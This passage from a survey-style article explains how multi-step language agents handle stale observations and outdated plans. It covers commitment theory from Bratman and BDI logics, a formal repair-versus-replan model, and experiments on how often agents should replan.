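# Stale memory and plan commitment in multi-step language agents

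## How an agent carries its history and its plan

A language agent is a large language model that software runs in a loop, so that it can act on an environment and read the results. It acts through tools, such as a command line or a web browser, or through a robot's body. Such agents write code, fill in web forms and carry objects around simulated kitchens. These tasks take many steps, and the world can change while the agent works. For example, a customer may cancel an order, a colleague may edit a file, or somebody may move a mug. The agent may then keep acting on an observation or a plan that is out of date. It may also change plans so often that it finishes none of them.

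### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The software puts the user's request into a prompt, together with general instructions and a list of available tools. The model reads the prompt and produces either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. The software runs any requested tool call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again with the entire extended prompt. The cycle repeats until the model produces a final answer, which may take hundreds of tool calls.

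Codex keeps each request stateless, so the server stores no information about the task between queries. Instead, the model receives the agent's history again at every step, as text containing the past observations, actions and reasoning. This text is the model's only source of information about the task, apart from what it learned in training.

To reduce cost, Codex keeps the old prompt as an exact prefix of the new one, because the provider can reuse its earlier computation only if the beginning of the prompt has not changed. When the working directory changes mid-conversation, Codex therefore appends a message with the new directory and leaves the old message unchanged. The history then contains both directories, and the model has to infer that the later one is current.

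### ReAct and plan-first agents

Many agents follow a pattern that *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) introduced. At each step, an ordinary agent chooses from the actions its environment accepts. A ReAct agent can also write any piece of language, called a thought. A thought does not change the environment or bring back an observation. It only adds text to the history, which the model reads at later steps. Thoughts can split a goal into parts, lay out a plan, note progress or adjust the plan after a surprise. In question answering, the model had to write a thought before every action, while in tasks with many actions it decided when to write one.

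A ReAct agent of this sort does not store its plan separately. The plan is text the model wrote some steps earlier, and it remains among old observations until a later thought replaces it.

Plan-first agents write down a plan before they act. *Plan-and-Act* (Erdogan, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses one model, the planner, to turn the request into steps, and a second, the executor, to turn each step into clicks and keystrokes. Given "Follow the top contributor of this GitHub project", the planner writes two steps: go to the Contributors section, then identify and follow the top contributor. It writes the second step before the page has shown who that is. Erdogan and colleagues point out that if the plan stays fixed and a search returns nothing, the executor may blindly carry on with the original steps. In their fuller design, the planner writes a new plan after every step, using the current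 page and the earlier plans and actions. The new plan can also carry facts forward, such as the contributor's name once the page has shown it.

*Does The Way You Plan Matter?* (2026) uses both arrangements for agents that operate websites. Its PlanAhead system writes one plan from the goal and a screenshot of the first page, then hands it to an executor, which has at most 30 actions. PlanAhead serves as a comparison for an agent that writes a new plan at every step. Codex falls between the two, with a tool called update_plan that the model can choose when to call.

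These designs differ in how much commitment they build in. Commitment means continuing to execute a plan without deciding at each step whether it is still the best one, and reconsideration means deciding whether to keep following the current plan. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, describes a trade-off between committing early and committing late. Early commitment keeps an agent's actions coherent but makes it fragile when something happens that the plan did not account for. Deferring commitment makes the agent more robust, but it requires more computation and sometimes reduces coherence. The survey expects the right balance to depend mostly on how uncertain the environment is and how many actions it allows. This seems sensible, though the survey notes that the link to predictability has not yet been cleanly tested.

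### Partial observability and belief

Many studies of these questions use ALFWorld (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020), a simulated household in which an agent types commands to find, move, heat, cool or clean objects, or to examine them under a lamp. Each command returns a short text, which is just "Nothing happens" if the command fails or changes nothing.

The agent in such a house sees what is at its present location and what its last action did. It cannot see into a closed drawer or the next room. This is partial observability: the true state of the environment, written s_t at step t, is hidden, and the agent receives only an observation o_t that depends on it. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, is a classic treatment of how to act under this condition. For a language agent, the material from which to infer the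 state is the history,

h_t = (task, o_1, a_1, o_2, a_2, ..., o_t),

where each a is an action. Wang, Leong and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Believing*, write the history of a household agent in this form.

In the formal theory, a belief is a probability for each possible state given the history: b_t(s) = P(s_t = s | h_t). Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026), in *Belief-State Engine*, set out the standard rule for updating it, which has two stages. The agent first predicts how the state may have moved on since the last step, using the probability T(s' | s, a_t) that state s turns into s' after action a_t:

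predicted b(s') = sum over s of T(s' | s, a_t) × b_t(s).

It then corrects the prediction with the new observation. It multiplies each state's probability by the chance of seeing that observation in that state, then rescales the probabilities so they add up to one.

The prediction stage is the one that matters for stale memory. Suppose an agent sees a mug on a table and walks away, and at every step there is a 5% chance that somebody permanently removes the mug. After ten steps without another look, the probability that the mug is still there is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%. An agent that skips the prediction stage still puts it at 100%. Chattopadhayay and Halder note that skipping this stage gives a wrong belief whenever the state can change.

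Language agents usually carry out neither stage explicitly. Wang and colleagues describe the common practice, in which the software appends everything to the history and relies on the model to infer the state of the world while it reasons about the next action. The line "On table 1, you see a mug 1" reads the same at step 40 as it did at step 2, and only its position shows its age. Chattopadhayay and Halder add that two histories that justify the same belief can lead a model to different actions merely because the text differs in order or format. So when researchers speak of a language agent's belief, they often mean what the agent takes to be true of the environment now, whether it has written this down or only behaves accordingly, rather than a probability distribution.

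An agent may also fail to use an observation that is in its history. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that sees a knife on the table it was asked about, reasons that it still needs to find a knife, and goes to look for one.

### One mug, four outcomes

A constructed example separates the failures. An agent in a house like ALFWorld's has to heat a mug and put it on a shelf. It sees the mug on the table, goes to the microwave and finds a bowl inside. It writes a plan to move the bowl to the countertop, fetch the mug from the table, heat it and put it on the shelf. While the agent is moving the bowl, someone else in the house moves the mug. The agent gets no message about this, so it is a silent change.

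Suppose the person has put the mug away in a drawer. When the agent goes back to the table to fetch it, the agent is acting on a stale fact, a remembered fact that was true when recorded but no longer is. The trip is hardly a mistake, because the agent had seen nothing to suggest that the mug had gone. But on arrival it receives a list of what is on the table, which does not include the mug. If the agent still tries to take the mug from the table, reads "Nothing happens" and tries again, it is acting on the stale fact despite having evidence against it.

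Now suppose the person has left the mug on the countertop where the agent sets down the bowl. The observation lists the mug, and the agent would answer correctly if asked where the mug is. It still walks to the table, because that is the next step of the plan. The agent is following a stale plan, meaning one based on facts or requirements that have since changed, even if the agent has the new ones in view.

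Plan thrashing is repeated switching between plans without new evidence that calls for it. A search can illustrate it. Suppose the mug is back in the drawer, and the agent arrives at the table and notices that the mug is gone. Five cabinets on one wall and five drawers on the opposite wall are all equally likely to hold it. Looking into one takes one step, and crossing the room takes three. The agent opens a cabinet, finds it empty, crosses the room to try a drawer, finds that empty too and goes back to the cabinets. The first empty cabinet is some evidence about where the mug is, but it doesn't justify crossing the room, because the nine remaining places are still equally likely and the next cabinet is closer than any drawer. If the mug is in the fourth drawer, an agent that keeps alternating finds it after eight openings and seven crossings, or 29 steps. Under a limit of 30 actions like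 PlanAhead's, it would have one action left, which is too few to heat anything.

The agent that succeeds starts from the same bare table. It drops the step that sent it there, decides to search all the cabinets and then all the drawers, and follows that order. It opens nine places instead of eight but crosses the room only once, and finds the mug after 12 steps. It then heats the mug and puts it on the shelf, as originally planned. This is a repair, because the agent changes the broken part of its plan and keeps the rest. Replanning would mean making a new plan from the current state.

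Remembering the latest fact and following a plan that fits it are separate abilities. The agent that walks past the mug on the countertop would pass a memory test, but its plan is text that it derived from an earlier observation. When a new observation arrives, nothing in the history rewrites the plan or marks it as doubtful. The model has to infer that the step "fetch the mug from the table" depended on the mug being on the table.

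Chen, Wang and Brinton (2026), in *Fresh Memory, Stale Plans*, make the same distinction for groups of agents that share a memory. In their example, a planner stores a plan to ship an order, and the customer then cancels. A second agent retrieves the latest plan and the latest requirement, including the cancellation, and ships the order anyway. They call an agent's state observation-current if its copies of the relevant facts match the present facts, and derivation-current if the facts used to make the plan still match the present facts. The shipping agent's state is observation-current but not derivation-current. In the household, the reverse could happen if an agent last saw the mug on the table but received a plan to fetch it from the countertop from a colleague who had just been in the kitchen. Telling these cases apart requires knowing which facts a plan came from. An ordinary history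 doesn't record this, although software can add checks that tie a plan to its inputs.

The successful search also shows that persistence is not in itself an error. That agent was right to carry on after five empty cabinets, because nothing it had seen suggested that the drawers were the wrong place to look. The agent that ignored the mug on the countertop also persisted, but its plan conflicted with something it had already observed. It is hard to tell these cases apart by counting how often an agent changes its plan or by looking only at whether it reached the goal. One has to compare the plan with what the agent had seen at the time. Checking the plan at every step takes time and computation, with little benefit when the environment rarely changes, so formal rules for reconsidering weigh that effort against the risk of following an outdated plan.

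### Long histories and compaction

An agent's history grows because the loop adds tool results, the model's own reasoning and the user's messages without removing anything, and each addition takes up room at every later step. A model can process only a limited amount of text in one query, called its context window. Developers also have a reason to act before a history reaches that limit. Isabella He (2026), in *Context engineering*, a guide from Anthropic, warns of "context rot", a decline in a model's ability to recall what is in its context as the context gets longer.

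The usual answer is compaction, which shortens the history by deleting or summarising older parts. In the summarising form, a model writes a summary of the conversation so far and the agent continues from that. According to He, this is "lossy by design", and an aggressive summary can drop details whose importance shows only later. A milder form, which He calls tool-result clearing, deletes old results but keeps a record of the calls, so the agent can call a tool again if it needs the data. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* also describes summarising the older turns while keeping the most recent ones word for word.

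Compaction can help an agent whose facts have gone stale by removing the old record that the mug was on the table. But it can also keep the plan step "next: fetch the mug from the table" and drop the observation that the mug has moved, in which case the agent can discover the conflict only by looking again. Outsiders can't always check which happened. In its developer guide, OpenAI describes a compacted item that carries earlier state and reasoning forward in encrypted form and is not meant for people to read.

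## Theory of when to keep a plan and when to reconsider it

Long before language models existed, philosophers and AI researchers asked when an agent should keep its plan. Early accounts list conditions under which an agent may drop an intention, while later ones compare the advantages and disadvantages of reconsidering and derive a threshold for doing so.

### Why agents form intentions

Much of this work starts from an argument by the philosopher Michael Bratman. In *Rational Planning Agency*, he says that a plan settles a question about the future, poses the problem of how to carry it out, and filters the possible answers. Suppose a woman decides on Monday to fly to Boston on Friday, and so doesn't have to weigh the trip again every morning. She now has to find a way to the airport, and she can turn down lunch on Friday without much thought.

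Intentions reduce how much an agent has to deliberate, which matters for any agent with a limited capacity to reason. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) applied this idea to artificial agents in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*. In their design, an agent's existing plans limit how much further reasoning it has to do.

Intentions also let others rely on an agent. A colleague in Boston can book a room for Friday afternoon because the woman has said she is coming. This second reason would apply even if she could reconsider her whole week instantly and without effort, because her colleague would still have booked the room.

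Both benefits require intentions to be somewhat stable. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews article on *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, a collection of Bratman's later essays, someone who has adopted a plan needs a special reason to give it up. But looking for special reasons is itself deliberation, which the plan was supposed to save. Bratman discusses a two-tier answer, in which one first asks which habits of reconsidering serve an agent well in the long run, and then judges a particular decision by whether it follows from such a habit. A good habit can thus lead an agent to keep a plan when reconsidering would have led to a better result. Bratman prefers a restricted version of this view for human beings, but conjectures that an unrestricted one may suit artificial planners with limited resources. That seems plausible, since an agent's designer has to choose a policy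 before knowing which cases the agent will meet.

### Blind, single-minded and open-minded commitment

*Persistence, Intention, and Commitment* (Cohen and Levesque, 1990) defines commitment by when an agent can drop a goal. A "fanatically committed" agent keeps a goal until it believes the goal is achieved or unachievable. An agent with a "relativized" commitment may also drop the goal when it believes another specified condition holds, for example that the person who requested it no longer wants it.

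Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, defined three strategies in a logic of beliefs, desires and intentions. In simplified notation, with X as the intended result, they are:

- Blind: INTEND(X) until BEL(X).
- Single-minded: INTEND(X) until BEL(X), or not BEL(X is possible).
- Open-minded: INTEND(X) until BEL(X), or not GOAL(X is possible).

If somebody has locked the mug that the agent has to heat in a cupboard, a blindly committed agent keeps trying to fetch it until it believes it has the mug. A single-minded agent stops once it believes it can't get the mug. An open-minded agent also stops if the mug is available but the user now wants a plate heated instead. Rao and Georgeff's logic allows an agent to have only goals it believes it can achieve, so the open-minded agent gives up whenever the single-minded one does. Rao and Georgeff also describe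 a mixed agent that can change its ends but does not reconsider a means once it has chosen one.

All the stopping conditions depend on what the agent believes. If it still believes that the mug is on the table, none of the three strategies gives it a reason to cancel the trip. Rao and Georgeff prove that a single-minded agent will come to believe it has achieved its aim if it performs only intended actions and keeps its beliefs about reaching the aim after each one. They consider it reasonable to expect this in "a world free of surprises". For the agent to actually achieve its aim, its beliefs must also be true.

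The conditions also leave out how good the plan is. Suppose the agent passes a second, identical mug on the way to the first. The first mug is still reachable and fetching it is still the agent's goal, so an agent with single-minded commitment to that plan will go past the nearer mug. Justifying a switch requires comparing the values of the two plans.

van Zee, Doder and colleagues (2020), in *Intention as Commitment toward Time*, add something else that the simple strategies lack, a record of what each intention assumes. In their logic, an agent cannot intend an action while believing that the action's preconditions fail. Their example is a household robot that intends to cook dinner. This intention depends on an intention to buy ingredients, which in turn depends on the assumption that friends are coming. If the robot learns that they are not, it should drop both intentions. This would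 catch many stale plans, but someone has to write down the preconditions, which a language agent's plan often leaves out.

Language agents have adopted only part of this tradition. In *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents*, Fan and Lan (2026) compared ten older designs with modern systems published up to July 2026. They found modern examples of the individual mechanisms, but no system in their sample combined persistent intentions with reconsideration and the ability to change the method in use.

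### Bold and cautious agents

The logics also don't specify how often an agent should check whether a stopping condition holds. Kinny and Georgeff (1991) studied this experimentally in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, using a simplified version of Tileworld, a simulated grid where holes appear and disappear and an agent earns points by reaching them. A bold agent finishes its current plan before deliberating again, while a cautious agent reconsiders at every opportunity.

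The bold agent did better when the world changed slowly relative to the agent's speed, because the cautious agent spent time reconsidering plans that were still good. The cautious agent did better when the world changed quickly, because it noticed sooner that a hole had disappeared or a better one had appeared.

A small calculation gives the same pattern. Suppose that at each step there is a small probability p that the plan breaks without notice, that every step on a broken plan is wasted, and that one check costs as much as c steps. An agent that checks every k steps pays c/k per step for checking. A break goes unnoticed for about k/2 steps on average, which adds about pk/2 per step in wasted effort. The total,

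c/k + pk/2,

is smallest at k = √(2c/p). If a check costs one step and the plan breaks with probability 0.5% per step, the agent should check about every 20 steps. At 5%, it should check about every six. A tenfold increase in the rate of change therefore calls for only about three times as many checks.

### The planning advantage

Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Plan*, write the trade-off for language agents. At step t the agent has a context c_t, made up of its history and latest observation, and an old plan p_(t−1). It can keep the old plan or write a new one, p_t. The planning advantage is

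A_plan = E[V(c_t, p_t) − V(c_t, p_(t−1))].

Here V is the future reward the agent can expect if it acts on the given plan, and E averages over the new plans the model might write. The advantage can be negative, because the new plans may be worse on average than the current one. It usually grows over time as the old plan fits the situation less well, and it can jump after a surprising observation. Paglieri and colleagues call this loss of fit "plan drift". A general plan drifts more slowly than a detailed list of moves, but gives less guidance.

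Against the advantage stand three costs:

C_plan = C_tokens + C_latency + C_noise.

The token cost is proportional to the length of the new plan. The latency cost comes from the time that planning takes, which matters for a robot and hardly at all in a game that waits for the player. The last term is the cost of instability. It represents the backtracking and the switching between subgoals that frequent replanning can cause:

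C_noise = k_noise × f_p × (1 − Q_p),

where f_p is how often the agent plans, Q_p is the average quality of its plans, and k_noise is a weight. With quality on a scale from 0 to 1, an agent that plans at every step with quality 0.9 has an instability cost of 0.1 × k_noise. So does an agent that plans at every fourth step with quality 0.6. If the plans are perfect, the cost is zero however often the agent replans.

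The agent should write a new plan when A_plan is greater than C_plan. Paglieri and colleagues do not have the agent calculate either quantity. They train it on task rewards minus the token cost, and expect the other costs to lower the task rewards. They offer the instability formula as a conceptual model and do not fit it to data. Because V is an expected future reward, it may already include some of the damage from erratic behaviour, so the terms do not precisely separate the losses.

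### Repair, replan or abandon

When something goes wrong, an agent can also repair its plan, or give up on the goal and perhaps hand the task to a person. Tewari (2026), in *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*, derives when each response is best.

Tewari works at Omega Venture Partners, an investment firm focused on AI, and discloses a possible financial interest in the paper's themes. The paper includes no experiments on agents. Its extensive numerical checks test whether the results follow from the assumptions, not whether the assumptions describe real agents. The argument therefore has to rest on the derivation, which is fairly short.

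Take a plan with n remaining steps, and let a disruption break one or more of them. Any step that depends on a broken step, directly or through other steps, is now in doubt as well. Let d be the share of the remaining steps that the disruption affects in this way, from 0 to 1. The payoffs of the three responses are:

- Repair: U_R(d) = V − Δ(d) − c_R(d) − σ n δ_R(d).
- Replan: U_P = V − c_P − σ n δ_P.
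- Abandon: U_A = W.

In these formulas, V is a single number, the value of completing the best plan available after the disruption. c_R(d) and c_P measure the computation and delay required to repair and to replan. Δ(d) is the quality gap, or how much less a repaired plan achieves than the best new one. δ_R(d) and δ_P measure how much repairing and replanning change the old plan, calculated as the number of actions that appear in only one of the two plans, divided by n. σ measures how much each such change burdens people or other agents who rely on the plan, such as a supervisor who has approved it. W is the value of giving up.

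Subtracting the second payoff from the first gives the repair premium:

φ(d) = [c_P − c_R(d)] − Δ(d) + σ n [δ_P − δ_R(d)].

The first bracket is what the agent saves by repairing its plan instead of planning from scratch. The formula then subtracts the quality gap, and the last term adds the disturbance to others that repair avoids. Repair is better than replanning if φ(d) is positive.

Tewari assumes that repair costs nothing when there is no damage, and that its cost, its quality gap and its distance from the old plan all grow with the damage d. Repair also never moves the plan further than replanning does. φ therefore starts above zero and falls steadily, so it crosses zero at most once, at a threshold d*. The agent should repair below d* and replan above it, as long as a new plan is worth more than W. If it is not, the agent should repair while U_R(d) exceeds W and otherwise abandon the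 goal.

Experiments with older planning software give some support to the assumption that repair changes a plan less than replanning does. Tewari cites experiments that Fox and colleagues published in 2006, in which repair changed 8.9% of the first-step actions in the original plans and replanning changed 66.0%. A 2026 comparison of travel-planning agents also supports the assumption.

### How far one broken step spreads

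The damage depends on how the steps depend on each other. Let R(G) be the number of pairs of steps in which the second depends on the first, directly or through others. A broken step affects itself and everything that depends on it. Averaged over all n steps, with each equally likely to break, the number of affected steps is therefore

1 + R(G)/n.

In a fully serial plan of 20 steps, each step needs the one before it, so there are 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs in which the later step depends directly or indirectly on the earlier one. One broken step then affects 1 + 190/20 = 10.5 steps on average, including itself, or 0.525 of the plan. If the plan instead consists of four independent chains of five steps, each chain contains 10 such pairs, for a total of 40. One broken step then affects 1 + 40/20 = 3 steps on average, or 0.15 of the plan.

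To see what this does to the decision, suppose that

- n = 20 and c_P = 10,
- c_R(d) = 12d and Δ(d) = 8d,
- δ_P = 0.6 and δ_R(d) = 0.5d.

The premium becomes

φ(d) = 10 − 20d + σ(12 − 10d).

If nobody relies on the plan, σ is 0 and the threshold is d* = 0.50. At σ = 0.5 the premium is 16 − 25d, and the threshold rises to 0.64. The premiums below are calculated from the average damage from one broken step.

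| Plan of 20 steps | Average d | φ at σ = 0 | φ at σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chain of 20 | 0.525 | −0.5: replan | 2.9: repair |
| Two chains of 10 | 0.275 | 4.5: repair | 9.1: repair |
| Four chains of 5 | 0.15 | 7.0: repair | 12.3: repair |

For the serial plan, the best response to average damage changes from replanning to repair when others rely on the plan. Replanning is only slightly better at σ = 0, so a stability penalty of about 0.07 is enough to reverse the result. In the four-chain plan, repair is better at both values of σ, whichever single step breaks, because a break can affect at most five steps, or 0.25 of the plan.

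An agent that knows which step has broken should base its decision on the actual damage instead of the average. In the serial plan at σ = 0, it should replan after a break in the first 10 steps and repair after a break in the last nine, while the two options tie at step 11. At σ = 0.5, it should replan only after a break in the first eight steps.

The option of giving up can change the answer again. Suppose V is 40 and handing the task to a person is worth 28. At σ = 0, a new plan is worth 30, so the agent should still replan after average damage to the serial plan. At σ = 0.5, a new plan is worth 24 and the repaired one about 26.9, so the agent should hand over the task. The agent should therefore switch from replanning to repair only if the alternative to finishing is worth less than the repaired plan.

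The count of affected steps can also exaggerate the damage. After the household agent has moved the bowl, three steps remain: fetch the mug from the table, heat it and put it on the shelf. If the mug has moved to the countertop, the formula gives d = 1 because both later steps need the mug, but the agent only has to fetch it from the countertop instead. Tewari acknowledges that when a substitute step has the same effect as the broken one, the steps that depend on it still work. The formula gives the number of steps that an agent may need to recheck, which can be much larger than the number it must change.

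### When the agent does not know the damage

The agent can use the threshold only if it knows d. Often it would first have to find d, for example by testing its tools or checking each remaining step against the new situation. Tewari treats whether to do this as a separate choice, in which the agent compares the effort of measuring the damage with the value of knowing it.

With the numbers above and σ = 0, suppose d is either 0.3 or 0.7 with equal probability. Without measuring d, the agent has an expected payoff of V − 10 whether it repairs or replans. If it measures first, it can repair when d is 0.3, for a payoff of V − 6, and replan when d is 0.7, for V − 10, which averages V − 8. Measuring is therefore worthwhile if the measurement itself lowers the payoff by less than 2. If d is either 0.6 or 0.9, replanning is best in both cases, so measuring has no benefit. Always replanning is thus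 reasonable where disruptions are reliably deep.

Even in this version, the agent knows that something has happened. After a silent change it may not know, and no threshold for reconsidering the plan applies until an observation prompts the agent to think about doing so. Tewari's model starts after the agent has detected a problem, so it is of little help with agents that fail to notice one. For those agents, the first question is how often to check for changes.

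### Continuing with a plan one would not choose afresh

An agent can also be right to continue with a plan that it would reject if it were starting from scratch. Suppose an agent has to convert a batch of files. Method A takes two minutes per file, method B takes one, and each takes 12 minutes to set up. If the agent had known about both methods at the start, it would have chosen B. But it has already set up A when it learns about B, and 10 files are left. Continuing with A takes 20 minutes and switching to B takes 22, including setup, so the agent should continue with A.

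This is different from the sunk-cost fallacy, in which someone continues because of what they have already spent. The comparison includes only the time still needed, not the 12 minutes already spent on A. With 15 files left, continuing would take 30 minutes and switching 27, so the agent should switch.

Tewari proves a general form of this for a plan that fits its environment less and less well over time. If every revision has a minimum cost, there is a range of small mismatches in which the best policy is to carry on. In a version with two periods, let θ be the loss per period from the poor fit, κ the cost of revising, and p the probability that a new disruption spoils the plan before the second period. The new disruption costs the same whether or not the agent has just revised, so that part cancels. Continuing then costs θ now and another θ with probability 1 − p. It is best if

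θ + (1 − p)θ ≤ κ, or θ ≤ κ/(2 − p).

With κ = 10 and p = 0.2, the limit is about 5.6. An agent that loses 5 per period should keep its plan because its expected loss is 9, compared with 10 for revising, but one that loses 6 should revise.

In this formula a higher p makes the agent more tolerant of a poor plan, since the next disruption may soon spoil a revised one too. Tewari's numerical solutions for a longer horizon showed the same effect in 22 of 25 sets of parameters. Kinny and Georgeff's apparently opposite finding concerns a different penalty. Tewari's model penalizes changing the plan but not detecting the mismatch, whereas Kinny and Georgeff's penalizes the cautious agent's deliberation, which lets it notice changes sooner. In a fast-changing world, it may therefore be right for an agent to check for changes often but seldom revise its plan.

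Tewari assumes that each repair makes the plan slightly worse to work with, and calls the accumulated burden "patch debt". If this burden grows large enough, the best policy is to repair the plan several times and then make a new one. The assumption would not hold for a repair that tidies the plan as a whole.

### If replanning were free

Language models have made it cheap to produce a new plan. Tewari considers the limit in which c_P falls to zero. If σ is also zero, the repair premium is

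φ(d) = −c_R(d) − Δ(d),

which is negative for any damage at all. The agent should then replan after every disturbance. With the numbers of the worked example and σ = 0.5, the threshold does not vanish but falls from 0.64 to 0.24. Tewari concludes that when replanning is free, other parties' reliance is the only reason left to keep a plan, and recommends that designers charge an agent for each change it makes. In Bratman's terms, free planning removes the need to save deliberation and leaves only the need to be predictable.

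An agent can get close to this position even if planning still takes computation. Tewari notes that a language model may use about the same number of tokens to repair a plan however damaged it is. If a new plan takes about as many tokens, c_P and c_R(d) cancel. Without reliance, repair then has no advantage, and the quality gap counts against it.

The instability cost is a serious objection to this conclusion. It harms the agent's own performance even when nobody else depends on the plan. Tewari's basic model omits it because the model defines V as the value of the best available plan, and replanning always finds that plan. If replanning uses no resources and is always perfect, it never makes the agent do worse. In the earlier search through cabinets and drawers, a planner like this would choose the next cabinet every time because it is closer. Each new plan would match the old one, so the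 agent would stay on course without any commitment.

An appendix to Tewari's paper drops the assumption of perfect replanning. Let replanning succeed with probability q, and let the agent receive W if it fails. With free replanning, no reliance and a repair that always works, the premium becomes

φ(d) = (1 − q)(V − W) − c_R(d) − Δ(d).

If V = 40, W = 0 and q = 0.9, the first term is 4 and the threshold is d* = 0.2. The agent should therefore repair its plan when up to a fifth of it is damaged, even though making a new plan takes no resources and nobody relies on the old one. The risk that a new plan ruins the task also grows as the agent replans more often. If each new plan has a 1% chance of ruining the task, an agent that replans at each of 20 steps has about an 18% chance of ruining it.

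Tewari's conclusion therefore holds for planning that is both free and reliable. An agent with less reliable plans has a further reason to commit to them, which is to protect itself from its own planning mistakes. It could avoid many of these mistakes by comparing each new plan with the old one and keeping the better, but a model that writes a poor plan may also misjudge it. In one of Paglieri and colleagues' tests, the agent that planned at every step backtracked the most, which fits this concern. A designer could raise σ to discourage such switching, but σ would then combine two burdens that should change differently as models improve. Better planning should reduce the harm from instability, but a supervisor who has approved a plan will still have to read the new one.

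## Experiments that vary how often an agent plans

To test whether frequent replanning harms agents, researchers have set how often they plan to different fixed rates and compared the results. Other experiments vary how far ahead the agent plans, or how much of a plan it changes after something goes wrong.

### Planning at fixed intervals

Paglieri and colleagues ran Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight language model, in two simulated environments. One was Crafter, a survival game similar to a two-dimensional Minecraft, in which the agent gathers materials, makes tools and fights creatures. The other was a graph search, in which the agent moves between numbered nodes toward a target but sees only nearby connections and can run into dead ends.

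The researchers told the agent to write a plan before every action, at fixed intervals such as every fourth action, or never. Between plans, the agent read its latest plan and chose an action. Each new plan replaced the old one in the history, which held at most 16 observations. They ran each setting 100 times.

In both environments, the agent did best at an intermediate interval. In Crafter, the results were:

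| When the agent planned | Average score | Average output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.343 | 560 |
| Every 4 steps | 0.379 | 11,511 |
| Every step | 0.349 | 38,836 |

Planning at every step took about 69 times as many tokens as never planning, and raised the score by only 0.006.

In the graph search, Paglieri and colleagues counted how often the agent backtracked to the node it had occupied two steps earlier, as a proxy for instability. The agent that planned at every step backtracked the most and reached the target less often than agents that planned at intermediate intervals. The agent that never planned also backtracked a lot. A written plan therefore seems to make an agent more stable, as long as the agent does not keep rewriting it.

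Backtracking is an imperfect measure of plan thrashing, because an agent has to backtrack out of dead ends too. Paglieri and colleagues also suggest that frequent planning may hurt performance by lengthening the context, which dilutes the model's attention. That effect was probably small here, since each new plan replaced the previous one.

The best interval depended on the model. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B did much worse the more often it planned, in Crafter and in a set of text adventures. In the graph search, Gemini 2.5 Flash did better with no plan, or with a plan every 16 steps (usually a single plan at the start), than with more frequent planning. Paglieri and colleagues suspect that the graph search was too easy for this model to need plans. Gemini's Crafter score also fell when it planned at every step, partly because it confused the marker for a plan with markers it had learned for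 its own reasoning.

Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, made a related comparison with newer models. They built one executor that writes a complete plan and follows it without changes, and another that reads the result of each step and revises the remaining steps if necessary. They ran both with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B on four benchmarks: ALFWorld, the web-task collections Mind2Web and WebArena, and SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent fixes reported problems in real software.

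Revising the plan helped all three models in ALFWorld. DeepSeek's success rate was 55.6% with a fixed plan and 63.3% with revision. But across the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, revising did better in seven and worse in five. On SWE-bench Verified, Gemma solved 24.7% of the tasks with a fixed plan and 17.0% when it could revise. Some of the other differences are small compared with the variation between repeated runs. Letting an agent revise its plan after every step therefore does not reliably help, even when the agent can choose to leave the plan unchanged.

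### Training a model to choose when to plan

An agent that plans at fixed intervals doesn't adjust its planning to what happens in the environment. Paglieri and colleagues first told models to plan only when necessary, but the models often planned at every step or not at all. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B to decide when to plan.

The model was first trained to imitate 1,024 Crafter games that the 70B model had played, planning every two to 12 steps. It learned to write a plan where the larger model had written one, and otherwise to give only an action. The model then played the game itself, and reinforcement learning strengthened the behaviour that earned rewards. For comparison, the researchers trained other agents on the same actions with the plans removed.

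| Training of the 8B model | Score without plans | Score when it chose when to plan |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.286 | 0.343 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 0.274 | 0.210 |
| Both | 0.298 | 0.387 |

With both stages, the small model slightly outscored the 70B model that planned every four steps, and it produced 85% fewer tokens. Without the imitation stage, the small model scored lower when it had the option to plan.

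As reinforcement learning went on, the agent planned less often and wrote shorter plans. Paglieri and colleagues had at first penalised frequent planning, but they removed the penalty because it often taught agents not to plan at all. In a separate test, a penalty on each planning token made plans fewer and shorter with little effect on the score. They suggest that a well-trained model no longer needs to write out all of its planning. If so, counting written plans would miss some of the planning an agent does.

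The score also does not measure whether the agent replanned at the right moments, so the researchers asked another model, GPT-5 mini, to judge the plans. Reinforcement learning raised the share of plans that the agent completed within 15 steps from 16% to 20%. It also raised the share of new plans that the judge considered justified, for instance because a monster had appeared, from 35% to 41%. Both gains are modest, and the two measures may overlap, because the judge was told to also count a new plan as justified if the agent had finished the old one.

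In one game, the trained agent dropped its current objective to look for food when its health was low. In another, it tried to craft an item without making sure the furnace it needed was nearby. When a person wrote the plans, the agent collected a diamond, which completed the game, after about 20 attempts. No agent managed this alone, so the quality of the plans seems to have limited the agent at least as much as its ability to follow them.

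Models also struggle to choose how to plan for a whole task. Besides the two executors described above, Oota and colleagues built a hierarchical one, which splits the task into subgoals and hands them to separate workers, and a search executor, which tries up to four plans, each from a fresh start, and has a judge pick the best result. When each model chose among the four executors, its choices did no better than assigning the same mix of executors to tasks at random. Adding examples to the prompt helped in most cases, and the largest gain was for DeepSeek in ALFWorld, from 65.6% to 81.2%.

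### Planning beyond what the agent has seen

An agent that plans less often usually has to plan further ahead, which requires guessing in an unexplored environment. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of dealing with the missing information. A conservative agent plans only as far as the task description and its own observations allow, for example into an unexplored room, and then extends the plan. An aggressive agent fills the gaps with assumptions, plans all the way to the goal and replans only when the environment rejects an action.

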